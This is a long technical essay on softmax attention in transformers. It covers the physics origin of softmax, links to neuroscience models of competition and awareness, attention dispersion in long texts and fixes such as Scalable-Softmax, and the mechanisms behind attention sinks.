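In *The "Softmax" Nonlinearity* (1993), Elfadel and Wyatt showed that the mathematics of softmax comes from statistical physics. They started from a contest in which exactly one of $n$ candidates wins, and gave each outcome an energy equal to minus the winner's score, so that higher-scoring outcomes have lower energy. In a physical system at temperature $T$, the probability of an outcome with energy $E$ is proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, so the probability that candidate $i$ wins equals its softmax weight.

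This derivation suggests that an attention weight of 0.53 can also be read as the fraction of the time a candidate would win if a contest with random noise and a single winner were run many times. The head computes the average of these contests without running them, and passes on the corresponding blend of values. All-or-none ignition at the threshold of awareness also gives a graded average over many trials. In that respect, softmax attention resembles the averaged data more than any single act of access.

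Elfadel and Wyatt also designed a softmax circuit. Its transistors physically compete for a fixed supply of current, so one can carry more only if others carry less. When the transistors run at low voltage, the current through each grows exponentially with its input voltage, and the currents divide in softmax proportions. The circuit computes all the exponentials, sums and ratios at once, in the time it takes to settle. However, it has no store and doesn't broadcast anything.

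The softmax had been used to choose labels. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues used it in machine translation to weight parts of the input. Each time their network produced a word, it weighted the positions of the source sentence by their relevance and summed the results. Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer around the same operation three years later.

The neuroscience models have a documented line of descent. Itti and colleagues took their division stage from Heeger, the 2009 paper on single neurons credits Lee and colleagues with the idea that attention works through normalization, and Reynolds and Heeger set out to combine normalization with biased competition. Elfadel and Wyatt draw on another tradition, citing work on statistical physics, optimization, circuit design and artificial neural networks, but no recordings of attention in animals. The two lines share a formula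 and an interest in winner-take-all, but neither shows that one line came from the other. Reynolds and Heeger's model is a "precursor" only in the weak sense that it described attention as a normalized competition five years before Bahdanau and colleagues did so in machine translation.

### Competition that settles over time

Softmax resolves the competition with a single division, whereas simulations of workspace access use units that inhibit each other and change step by step until the network settles. In their 2005 review *Consciousness*, Maia and Cleeremans find this mutual inhibition in models of attention, working memory and cognitive control, as well as the workspace.

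A toy network with two units shows what the extra steps add. At each step, a unit's new activity is 1.5 times its own activity minus 0.5 times the other's, and it cannot go below 0 or above 1. The units start at 0.55 and 0.45, which are the softmax weights for logits of 0.2 and 0:

| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
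| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The small lead doubles at every step until one unit has everything. Now suppose the second unit receives a single extra input of 0.4. If this comes at the first step, the second unit rises to 0.80 and goes on to win. If it comes after the fourth step, the inhibition from the first unit cancels it and nothing changes. Adding 0.4 to the second logit of the softmax would reverse the weights to 0.45 and 0.55 at any time, because the formula has no record of who was ahead. (The toy network has no threshold, though. It would need some leakage, so that weak activity dies out, before it could reproduce a failed ignition.)

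Taking time is not enough to produce this effect. To explain their recordings from V2 and V4, Desimone and his colleagues used an equation for a neuron's activity $y$ that Stephen Grossberg had introduced in 1973:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = (B - y)E - yI - Ay$$

$E$ and $I$ are the total excitation and inhibition that reach the neuron, $B$ is its maximum response, and $A$ is the rate at which its activity decays. The activity stops changing when $y = BE/(E + I + A)$, which is again a division with a constant in the denominator. A normalized response can therefore be the end point of a process in time. For given inputs, this neuron reaches the same end point from any starting activity, whereas the toy network has two possible end points and its early history determines which one it reaches.

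In 2003, Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux used this dependence on history to simulate the attentional blink. According to Maia and Cleeremans, the model has two four-stage pathways, one for each of two successive stimuli. Connections run up and down each pathway, and the two pathways inhibit each other at the top two stages. The first stimulus sets up activity that briefly sustains itself. If the second arrives during that time, it reaches the early stages but cannot get established at the later ones. Maia and Cleeremans argue that mutual inhibition also explains why access tends to be all-or-none even though the processing before it is graded.

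They also point out that the only influence from above in this simulation is activity left over from the first stimulus. Other models they review include a lasting bias from prefrontal cortex, such as Desimone and Duncan's template. A fuller account of access would need both the lasting bias, to favour what matters for the task, and the leftover activity, to keep a winner in place.

Competition in visual attention takes time as well. Desimone and Duncan describe an experiment that recorded neurons in inferior temporal cortex while monkeys saw a picture, kept it in mind, and then looked towards the matching picture when it appeared beside another. At first, the neurons responded to their preferred picture whether or not it was the target. Within 200 milliseconds, the neurons that preferred the other picture were suppressed, and they stayed suppressed until well after the eyes had moved. A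 softmax head would weight the two pictures immediately and carry no suppression over to the next query.

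## Measure how sharply a head selects, and repeat the measurement at greater length

Unlike the suppressed neurons in the monkey experiment, every losing position in a softmax head keeps a small share of the attention, and a long text has thousands of losing positions. The leading position's share therefore depends on how many others it competes with, so a measurement at one length cannot show how exclusive a head is.

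### Largest weight, entropy and logit spread

The largest weight is the most direct measure. It is 1 when one position receives all the weight and $1/n$ when the head averages $n$ positions equally. It is misleading when several positions carry the same content, as with the repeated name, whose combined share rose while the largest weight fell. A large weight may also belong to an attention sink.

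Entropy takes all the weights into account:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ln w_i$$

The entropy $H$ of a head's attention weights is 0 when one position has all the weight and $\ln n$ when all $n$ weights are equal, and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. The weights 0.53, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.03 have an entropy of 1.05, which corresponds to 2.9 positions. But different heads can have the same entropy. If one position gets half the weight and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the effective number is 63, the same as for a head that averages 63 positions equally and has no leading position. Entropies from texts of different lengths are also hard to compare, because the maximum, $\ln n$, rises with length.

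The logit spread limits how large any weight can be, but it depends only on the highest and lowest logits. With 1,000 positions and a spread of 5, the largest weight is 0.13 if one logit is 5 and the rest are 0, but only about 0.001 if 999 logits are 5 and one is 0. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, therefore count how many other logits lie within each distance of the highest one.

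### Why every weight shrinks in the end

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that dispersion is unavoidable when logits have fixed limits. Suppose that every logit lies between $m$ and $M$, however long the text becomes. The numerator of a softmax weight is then at most $e^{M/T}$, and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^{m/T}$. It follows that

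$$w_i \le \frac{e^{M/T}}{n\,e^{m/T}} = \frac{1}{n}\,e^{(M-m)/T}$$

Swapping $m$ and $M$ gives a lower limit in the same way. With $s = M - m$, the largest spread the logits can have,

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-s/T} \;\le\; w_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{s/T}$$

Since $s$ and $T$ are constants, doubling $n$ halves both limits. Every weight, including the largest, therefore falls towards zero in proportion to $1/n$. The proof holds only for temperatures above zero, so it does not apply to hard winner-take-all.

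A transformer could also avoid dispersion if its logits kept growing with the length of the text. Veličković and colleagues rule this out for models made of feed-forward networks and softmax attention, if the inputs come from a finite vocabulary. A finite vocabulary gives a finite set of starting vectors, which is bounded. A head outputs a weighted average of its values, so the output stays within the region they span. A feed-forward network computes a continuous function, which maps a closed and bounded region to another one. Applied layer by layer, this argument bounds the queries and keys at every depth, regardless of the number of positions. Their dot products are therefore bounded too, so every head that reads the whole text must eventually disperse as the text grows.

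Some designs don't meet these assumptions. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) describes several ways for softmax to imitate hard selection at any length, including a temperature that changes with length, rounding, and position encodings that grow without limit. A head that reads only a fixed window of recent positions also stops gaining competitors once the window is full.

Dispersion can force a model into errors. Suppose a head must help find the largest item in a list that holds one $a$ and many copies of a smaller item, $b$. The head outputs a blend of the values for $a$ and $b$. Once the weight on $a$ is too small to register in the computer's number format, the blend is the same as for a list of $b$s alone, even if $a$ still has hundreds of times the weight of any single $b$. The model then gives both lists the same answer, which must be wrong for one of them.

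### How large a lead has to be

How soon this happens depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of program code to two versions of Gemma, an open language model from Google. In the version with 2 billion parameters, the spread ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads, averaging 5.69. In the 7-billion version, it ranged from 0.09 to 32.74, averaging 5.82.

A spread of 5.69 favours the leader most when one key has the highest logit and all the others share the lowest. The leader then counts for $e^{5.69} \approx 296$ times as much as each rival, and its weight is $296/(296 + n - 1)$. The table gives this weight at temperature 1, the weight for the largest spread in the smaller Gemma, and the lead that would secure half the weight:

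| Positions | Weight with a lead of 5.69 | Weight with a lead of 14.78 | Lead needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 8.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.72 | 13.8 |

The last column comes from solving for the lead. If the leader is to hold a share $p$ against $n - 1$ equal rivals, its lead $g$ must satisfy

$$p = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n - 1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

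The second term is fixed once $p$ is chosen, so the lead has to grow with the logarithm of $n$. Each doubling of the text adds about 0.69 to the lead a position needs. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list this requirement as one reason models effectively use much less text than they can nominally accept. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth for softmax and shows that a rule that can give losing positions exactly zero weight avoids it.

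Training enlarges the leads, but slowly. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) explain why in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*. Once a head has learned which keys to prefer, the remaining loss comes mostly from near-ties and falls as $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the typical size of the logits. The slope of this loss, and therefore the growth rate of $\beta$, is proportional to $1/\beta^2$, which makes $\beta^3$ proportional to training time. Doubling the logits then takes eight times as much training, with each step weighted by its learning rate. In the Pythia family of open language models, Liu and colleagues found that the logits of some attention heads grew at close to this rate late in training.

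### A head that finds the maximum

To study dispersion in isolation, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head. Each input was a set of items, each with a priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten class labels. The network had to predict the label of the item with the highest priority. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items, then tested it on sets that doubled in size up to 16,384 items. On the training sizes, the head concentrated its weight on the right item. On larger sets, the weights became closer to uniform.

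Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, repeated the test with 100 training runs instead of ten. Both groups also tried adaptive temperature, a method that sharpens the weights after training. Accuracy in percent was:

| Items | Veličković and colleagues | With adaptive temperature | Li and colleagues | With adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
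| 16 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 128 | 89.7 | 89.9 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| 1,024 | 53.8 | 57.7 | 78.0 | 81.2 |
| 4,096 | 22.6 | 24.9 | 44.2 | 54.2 |
| 16,384 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 20.8 | 27.1 |

Guessing would score 10%, so the network in the first column ends up close to chance. But dispersion is probably not the only cause. The priorities are random numbers between 0 and 1, and with $n$ items the average distance between the highest and the second highest is $1/(n+1)$. That is 0.06 with 16 items and 0.00006 with 16,384. Larger sets therefore have much closer competitors as well as more of them, and a head that made small errors in ranking the top items would fail even if its selection were perfectly sharp.

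Li and colleagues also found that averaging over more positions makes the head's output vary less from one input to the next. The network after the head then receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. Applying layer normalization, which rescales the output to a standard size, raised accuracy at 16,384 items from 20.8% to 22.6%. Combining it with adaptive temperature raised accuracy to 30.4%. They found the same drop in variation in the first layer of Meta's language model Llama-3.2-1B, including on ordinary sentences.

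Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of a list and measured the entropy of its first-layer heads as the list grew. The entropy rose, which is consistent with dispersion. On its own, this is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, because entropy also rises in a head that keeps half its weight on one position and spreads the other half over a growing list.

### Lowering the temperature after training

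The lemma fails at temperature zero, so one fix is to train a model normally and then give all the weight to the highest logit, but this works only if that logit belongs to the right item. Veličković and colleagues show that a head can increase the spread of its logits only through larger query and key matrices or longer input vectors, and normalization usually limits the vectors' length. Large matrices encourage overfitting, which makes the wrong item more likely to have the highest logit in an unfamiliar, larger set.

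Suppose the right item has a logit of 5.0, a wrong one has 5.2, and 1,000 others have 0. At temperature 1, the right item gets only 0.11 of the weight, because the 1,000 others together get most of it. At 0.5, it gets 0.39. At 0.25, it falls to 0.31, because the wrong item gains more weight than the 1,000 others lose. At zero, it gets none. A moderate temperature reduces the weight on the many low-scoring items without putting all of it on the top-scoring item, which may be the wrong one.

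Adaptive temperature is meant to find this middle ground. Veličković and colleagues collected cases in which the right item did not have the highest logit and worked out which temperature would have given it the most weight. They then fitted a curve that predicts this temperature from the entropy of the original weights. An entropy of 1 gives a temperature of about 0.79, and an entropy of 3 gives about 0.44. The method never raises the temperature above 1. In the max-finding test, it helped at every size from 64 items upwards, but by no more than about four percentage points in the original runs. The fitted temperature levels off well above zero, so the lemma still applies.

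Adding the same curve to a full language model only after training did not work on CLRS-Text, a benchmark of thirty algorithms written out as text. A single number there often takes up several tokens, so forcing a head onto one token is a mistake. When Veličković and colleagues used adaptive temperature both during and after fine-tuning Gemma 2B, the model did better on nearly all thirty algorithms. The exceptions included Heapsort and Bubble Sort, whose inputs take up more of the text window than the curve was fitted for.

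### Scaling the logits with length

If the lead has to grow with $\ln n$, a model can multiply its logits by a factor that does. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, proposes the weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{(c \ln n)\,z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{(c \ln n)\,z_j}} = \frac{n^{c z_i}}{\sum_{j} n^{c z_j}}$$

where each head learns its own number $c$. For a leader that stands $g$ above $n - 1$ equal rivals, dividing top and bottom by the leader's term gives

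$$w_{\text{leader}} = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,n^{-cg}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + n^{\,1-cg}}$$

As the text grows, the leader's weight approaches 1 if $cg$ is greater than 1, because the power of $n$ in the denominator is then negative, and approaches 0 if $cg$ is less than 1. The threshold lead is therefore $1/c$ at any length, or 2.3 when $c = 0.43$. With that value of $c$, a lead of 5 among 1,000 positions gets a weight of 0.9996, compared with 0.13 under ordinary softmax.

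Nakanishi found the logarithm by experiment. A small language model learned a separate multiplier for each text length up to 1,024, and the multipliers followed a logarithmic curve plus a constant. Models trained with Scalable-Softmax from the start could find a seven-digit number hidden in texts about ten times as long as their training texts, where the standard model failed. Part of this advantage may come from a change Nakanishi made, without retraining, to how the models encode position in the long texts. The standard model did much worse after this change, even on short texts. Models switched to Scalable-Softmax late in training or afterwards did better than the standard model but much worse than models that used it throughout.

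Too much sharpening is also harmful. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analysed a simplified model in which each position matches itself best and matches all others almost equally. They found the same kind of threshold. Below it, every position receives nearly the same average. Above it, each position attends only to itself, so no information moves between positions.

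The logarithm is not a universal law, however, because the right factor depends on how many rivals are close to the leader. Hayase and Karakida write $N(t)$ for the number of positions, including the leader, whose logits lie within $t$ of the highest, and they prove that the critical multiplier is of the order of

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

Suppose a leader has nine rivals that score 0.5 lower and 990 that score 5 lower. The critical multiplier is the larger of $\ln 10 / 0.5 = 4.6$, for the leader and its near rivals, and $\ln 1000 / 5 = 1.4$, for all 1,000 positions. At a multiplier of 4.6, the leader gets 0.53 of the weight. Adding 9,000 more positions that score 5 lower raises the second figure only to 1.8, so the critical multiplier stays at 4.6.

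Hayase and Karakida got the best predictions from Qwen-7B-Chat, an Alibaba language model, beyond its training length when the multiplier grew roughly as $(\ln n)^2$ or a little faster. When they repeated Nakanishi's experiment with learned multipliers, $\ln n$ raised to a power of 0.4 to 0.5 fitted better than $\ln n$ raised to 1, though they left out the constant that Nakanishi's curve had included. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) finds that the multiplier must grow as a power of $n$ when keys scatter randomly around the query's direction, because a longer text then keeps adding keys that match the query almost as well as the best one.

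### Retrieval from a million tokens

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, tested dispersion on a practical task. They trained BlockSearch, a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, on collections of 256 documents to answer a question with the four-digit code of the right document. With 500 documents from the MS MARCO dataset, its first answer was right for 95.8% of questions. With 10,000 documents, or about 950,000 tokens, it was right for 0.2%. The accuracy of Google's Gemini-3-flash, which was not trained for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%.

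Gollapudi and colleagues then looked at layer 19, where the model settles on the first digit. In the six heads that did the retrieving, the right document's share of the weight fell from 0.82 to 0.002. Its contribution to the layer's output fell as well:

| Documents | First answer right (%) | Right document's weight | Its contribution relative to the whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
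| 1,000 | 75.2 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 43.8 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The paper calls this attention dilution and treats it as the main cause of the collapse, but in its measurements the increase in the number of documents accounts for less than half of the fall. Between 500 and 10,000 documents, the log odds in favour of the right document dropped by 7.94. Making the collection 20 times as large would alone have lowered them by $\ln 20 = 3.00$, leaving the right document with about 0.2 of the weight instead of 0.002. The other 4.94 came from a fall in the right document's logits relative to those of the other documents.

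The right document's highest logit fell from 25.3 to 13.9. The document's keys are very unlikely to be the cause, because BlockSearch encodes each document separately. The query, however, comes from tokens that attended to the whole collection in every earlier layer. Dilution in those layers most likely made the query less distinct before it reached layer 19. This agrees with Veličković and colleagues' point that a dispersed layer outputs vectors that are more alike, which reduces the spread available to the next layer.

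The task also became harder. The full collection contains 24 misleadingly similar documents for each question, while the 500-document version contains very few. A conventional retriever turns the question and each document into vectors and picks the closest match, so extra documents cannot dilute its choice, yet its score still fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. Most of BlockSearch's loss would therefore probably have occurred without dispersion, and softmax can explain roughly the remaining drop from 20% to zero.

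The repairs recovered most of that difference. Scalable-Softmax raised accuracy at 10,000 documents to about 17%. Keeping only the 256 best-scoring documents, from layer 17 onwards, raised it to 18.8%, and combining the two raised it to about 20%. Yet Scalable-Softmax raised the right document's weight only to 0.019, because it increased that document's logits but increased the other documents' logits even more.

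### When dispersion does no harm

The theorem describes what happens as $n$ grows without end, but actual texts are finite. The upper limit on a weight only starts to matter once $n$ exceeds $e^{s/T}$. For the average spread in Gemma 2B, this threshold is 296 positions, well within everyday use. For its largest spread, it is about 2.6 million, and for the largest in Gemma 7B it is more than a hundred trillion. These are best cases, since the highest score usually has others close to it. Still, a few very selective heads could stay sharp over any text their model will ever read. Computers also round numbers, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) points out that if the exponentials of the lower-scoring positions are small enough to round to zero, softmax selects exactly as hard attention would.

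Some tasks also call for an average, such as estimating how much of a text is in French, and a head that disperses its attention computes that average correctly.

The theorem also concerns individual positions, and the same content can appear at many of them. Suppose 1% of the positions in a text mention a topic, and each has a lead of 5.69 over the rest. Together they get 0.75 of the weight, whether the text has 1,000 positions or a million. Each position's weight shrinks as $1/n$, but the number of positions that mention the topic grows in proportion to $n$. Dispersion is a problem for content that appears only once, such as a single fact in a long document.

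### What weak competitors do to a winner

A global workspace should protect this kind of content. At any moment, nearly all the competing processors are losing, and if each loser weakened the winner slightly, a busy brain could hardly be conscious of anything in particular. In the two-unit network described earlier, the loser's activity drops to zero, so it no longer inhibits the winner.

Softmax still gives some weight to positions with lower scores. A position whose score is 5.69 higher than each rival's gets 296 times the weight of any one of them, but 296 such rivals together get as much weight as it does, even though none of their scores has increased. Something similar happens in the brain at an earlier stage of processing, where the V4 neurons responded less to a strong bar when a weak one appeared next to it. In this respect, too, softmax is closer to sensory competition than to workspace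 access.

Scalable-Softmax comes closer to what a workspace needs. Once a leader is more than $1/c$ ahead, adding competitors cannot dilute its attention weight toward zero, as long as they too stay more than $1/c$ behind. Like ordinary softmax, though, it lacks the absolute threshold that ignition has, and it does not protect a content that has already won.

A direct test would add many weak competitors to a text, hold their logits fixed and track the combined share of the winning content. In ordinary softmax, that share should fall slightly with each addition, whereas in a workspace it should stay steady until one competitor is strong enough to take over. The retrieval experiment is an imperfect version of this test, because it added strong competitors along with the weak ones. Even so, the right document's contribution faded gradually, while the layer's total output shrank by only about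 a third. A mixture of many other documents replaced that contribution, whereas in a workspace a single competitor should have replaced it.

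## Recognize a head that has nothing to select

When we measure sharpness, we assume that the text contains something for the head to find. Often it doesn't. For example, a head that links pronouns to names has nothing to find at a comma, but its weights must still sum to one.

If four positions match a query equally badly, each with a logit of −8, softmax gives each a weight of 0.25, just as it would if all four logits were 8. If the values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, the head adds 25 to the residual stream, although none of the four positions is relevant.

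Training can give the head an attention sink, a position that takes most of the weight by default when nothing matches. If a fifth position has a value of 0 and a logit of −3, it takes 0.974 of the weight, and the output falls from 25 to 0.66. The head then writes almost nothing, which is called a no-op. It can still respond when a real match appears. If the second position's logit rises to 2, that position takes 0.993 of the weight and the output becomes 19.9.

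Like any other leader, a sink suffers from dispersion, so it needs a larger lead to keep the head quiet in a longer text.

### The failure that revealed sinks

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that researchers described this pattern in 2019, under names such as "null attention" and "no-op". Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted language models to process text of unlimited length, but a model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier positions, so its memory use grows with the text. The obvious remedy is to keep only the most recent keys and values.

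Keeping only the latest positions in memory failed badly. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain. Perplexity was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 positions in memory, but 5.40 with the first four positions and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so it hardly mattered which words were in those positions.

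Deleting a sink removes most of the softmax's denominator. In the small example, the four bad matches would then receive all the weight, and the output would rise from 0.66 to 25. In Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues found heavy attention to the first position in every layer above the second, so deleting that position would cause this kind of error in many heads at once.

### Why the first position becomes the sink

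Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first position more than 0.3 of its attention weight on average. By that measure, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B had a sink on ordinary text, and 91% had one on random tokens. The researchers also trained small language models of about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and became more common after that. With much less training data, they did not form.

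In Llama-3-8B, the first position has much shorter keys and values than the others. A short key would normally give a low logit, but this one points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which more than makes up for its length. Because the value is also short, a large weight on it adds little to the output.

To test whether a sink needs a small value, Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra slot with a learned key and a fixed value, and varied the length of that value:

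| Length of the slot's value | Heads with a sink on the slot (%) | Heads with a sink on the first position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 70.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 44.4 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 25.9 |

The models predicted text about equally well in all four cases. The slot absorbed the spare attention weight when it was harmless, but when attending to it would have added a large unwanted vector, sinks returned to the first position, where training could still shrink the value vector.

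The causal mask helps explain why the sink forms at the first position, because only that position is visible to every query. But when Gu and colleagues put the same token in second or third place in every training text, the sink moved there. And in models whose heads attend only to a window of recent positions, the earliest position in the window usually did not become a sink. A good sink apparently needs a vector that is reliable throughout training and that many queries can attend to.

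Models without a causal mask have sinks too. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists separator markers in the early language model BERT and background patches in vision transformers as sinks.

Models differ in how the first position gets its high logit. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the process in the smallest version of GPT-2. Each head adds a fixed vector, the query bias, to all its queries, so a key that points the same way gets a higher logit from every query. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position in the text. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position's vector into a few very large numbers, and the key matrices of later layers turn those numbers into a key that points the same way as the query bias.

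They then disrupted parts of this circuit and measured the weight that later tokens gave to the first position. This weight was 0.563 in the intact model. Removing the query biases lowered it to 0.251, and replacing the first position's code with the second's lowered it to 0.017. Erasing the first token's identity left it almost unchanged, at 0.561. But other models form sinks without a query bias, and some do so without any position codes. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single circuit produces all sinks, which suggests that different circuits serve the same function in different models.

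### Sinks as a brake on mixing

A head can stay idle by putting its attention weight on a sink, but this doesn't explain why so many heads in large models are idle so often. Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks keep the vectors at different positions from becoming too similar.

Each attention layer replaces part of what a position holds with an average over other positions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares repeated averaging to stirring dabs of paint, which first form swirls and eventually become one colour. The residual stream slows this down, because each position keeps its own vector and adds the average to it, but a model with many layers and a long text still does a great deal of averaging.

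Barbero and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how strongly a change at one position can affect another. They multiply the attention weights along each route between the two positions, then add up the results. A route through three heads contributes 0.125 if each weight is 0.5, but only 0.001 if each is 0.1. A sink lowers the weights on all the other positions, which weakens these routes.

They tested this in Gemma 7B by changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread. It spread much further when they removed the start-of-text marker, which normally serves as the sink. This result is only suggestive, because removing the marker also disrupts a model that learned to depend on it, as the streaming failure showed.

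The account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues found both patterns, the first in the Llama 3.1 family and the second in models they trained themselves. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, about 80% of heads had strong sinks. The mixing account is compatible with the sum-to-one account. Because a head's weights must sum to one, it needs somewhere to put them in order to stay idle, and the danger of mixing explains why training would keep many heads idle.

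### A task that cannot be solved without a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) shows that sinks are unavoidable for at least one kind of task, so a better training method could not eliminate them there.

The input is a start marker followed by tokens with random contents. One of these tokens is flagged as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the contents of all tokens so far, excluding the marker. Everywhere else it must output zero. If the contents are 4, 2 and 6 and the third token is the trigger, the correct outputs are 0, 0 and 4.

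The main theorem concerns a single softmax head under a causal mask. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model whose worst error is at most $\eta$ gives the start marker at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the inputs. The argument is by contradiction:

1. The marker's position can attend only to itself, so its weight there is 1. Since it must output zero, the marker's value must be close to zero.
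2. Suppose a later position that should be idle gives a substantial weight to some ordinary token. Its output is still near zero, perhaps because other values cancel that token's contribution. But the model must also be right on shorter texts, in which those other tokens are missing. Removing competitors can only raise a softmax weight, so the token's own value must be close to zero as well.
3. At the trigger, the head uses the same value matrix. Take two tokens whose values are both close to zero but whose contents differ. Swapping one for the other changes the average that the head should report. The head's output can change only by including more or less of the trigger's own value, and the proof chooses a difference that this cannot reproduce. The model must therefore be wrong on at least one of the two texts.

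So a head cannot hide its idle weight on ordinary tokens, because it needs their values intact for the moment when the trigger appears.

ReLU attention avoids this problem because it replaces negative scores with zero and does not force the weights to sum to one. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU head with positive scores at the trigger and zeros everywhere else, which solves the task exactly and puts no weight on the marker. In experiments with 16-token sequences, trained softmax heads put nearly all their weight on the marker whenever they should have been idle, while ReLU heads put almost none there.

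For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer forms a sink at some idle position. It also leaves out the residual stream, feed-forward networks and multiple heads per layer. Ran-Milo's experiments included residual connections and several heads, and sinks still formed. However, in a model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head did not form one.

Some heads in real models behave much like the one in the task. Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. Among the value vectors they plotted for this head, the start marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the longest. Ran-Milo also points to a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on code but attends to the first position on Wikipedia text. These cases show that the task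 is realistic, but they don't establish how many sinks in large models exist for this reason.

### Idle sinks and working sinks

Attention weights don't show how long a sink's value vector is. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes no-op sinks from broadcast sinks. A no-op sink has a value vector close to zero, so heads that attend to it write almost nothing. A broadcast sink has a value vector about as long as those of ordinary positions, so heads that attend to it add nearly the same vector at every position.

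A little algebra shows why an idle sink must have a small value. Suppose the sink gets at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight, no value is longer than $V$, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$. The other positions can contribute at most $\varepsilon V$, so the sink's own contribution cannot exceed $\delta + \varepsilon V$. Dividing by its weight gives

$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

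If a head puts 95% of its weight on the sink, no value vector is longer than 10, and the output is no longer than 0.1, then the sink's value vector has a length of at most 0.63.

Broadcast sinks show a different sign, a rank-one pattern in which the updates are all multiples of a single vector. This happens when every position puts nearly all its attention weight on one source. To isolate the pattern, Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer model to add a rotated copy of one chosen token to every position. The first layer learned to attend to the chosen token, whose value vector was about as long as the others.

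They then examined DINOv2, a family of vision transformers, and found both kinds of sink in the same model. In early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, sinks tended to have rank-one updates and value vectors of normal length.

Length alone doesn't prove that a value matters, so Fesser and colleagues also changed the values and measured the effect on the model's final representation of the image. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero changed little, while replacing it with an ordinary position's value was disruptive. For broadcast sinks, setting the value to zero had a large effect, but replacing it with the value from the same sink in another image had a much smaller one, so their contribution was largely the same from image to image.

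This sameness is guaranteed in a language model whose input always begins with the same marker. The causal mask prevents the marker's position from reading any other position, so its key and value in each head are the same for every text, and even a large value there can only act as a constant.

### Two awkward cases

If sinks exist because weights must sum to one, removing that rule should remove them. Gu and colleagues tested this with sigmoid attention, which turns each logit into a weight between 0 and 1 without dividing by a total. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2%, while the prediction error barely rose. In their smaller models, restoring the division brought the sinks back.

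Mamba, a language model architecture without softmax attention, is harder to fit into this account. It reads a text in order and updates a running summary. Each output can still be written as a sum of the earlier inputs multiplied by coefficients, which researchers call Mamba's hidden attention. These coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one. Ran-Milo, citing earlier work, lists Mamba among the architectures without sinks, but *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports a sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B. The model's hidden attention is spread fairly evenly in the first layer and concentrates on the first token in later ones, until that token dominates nearly all the others.

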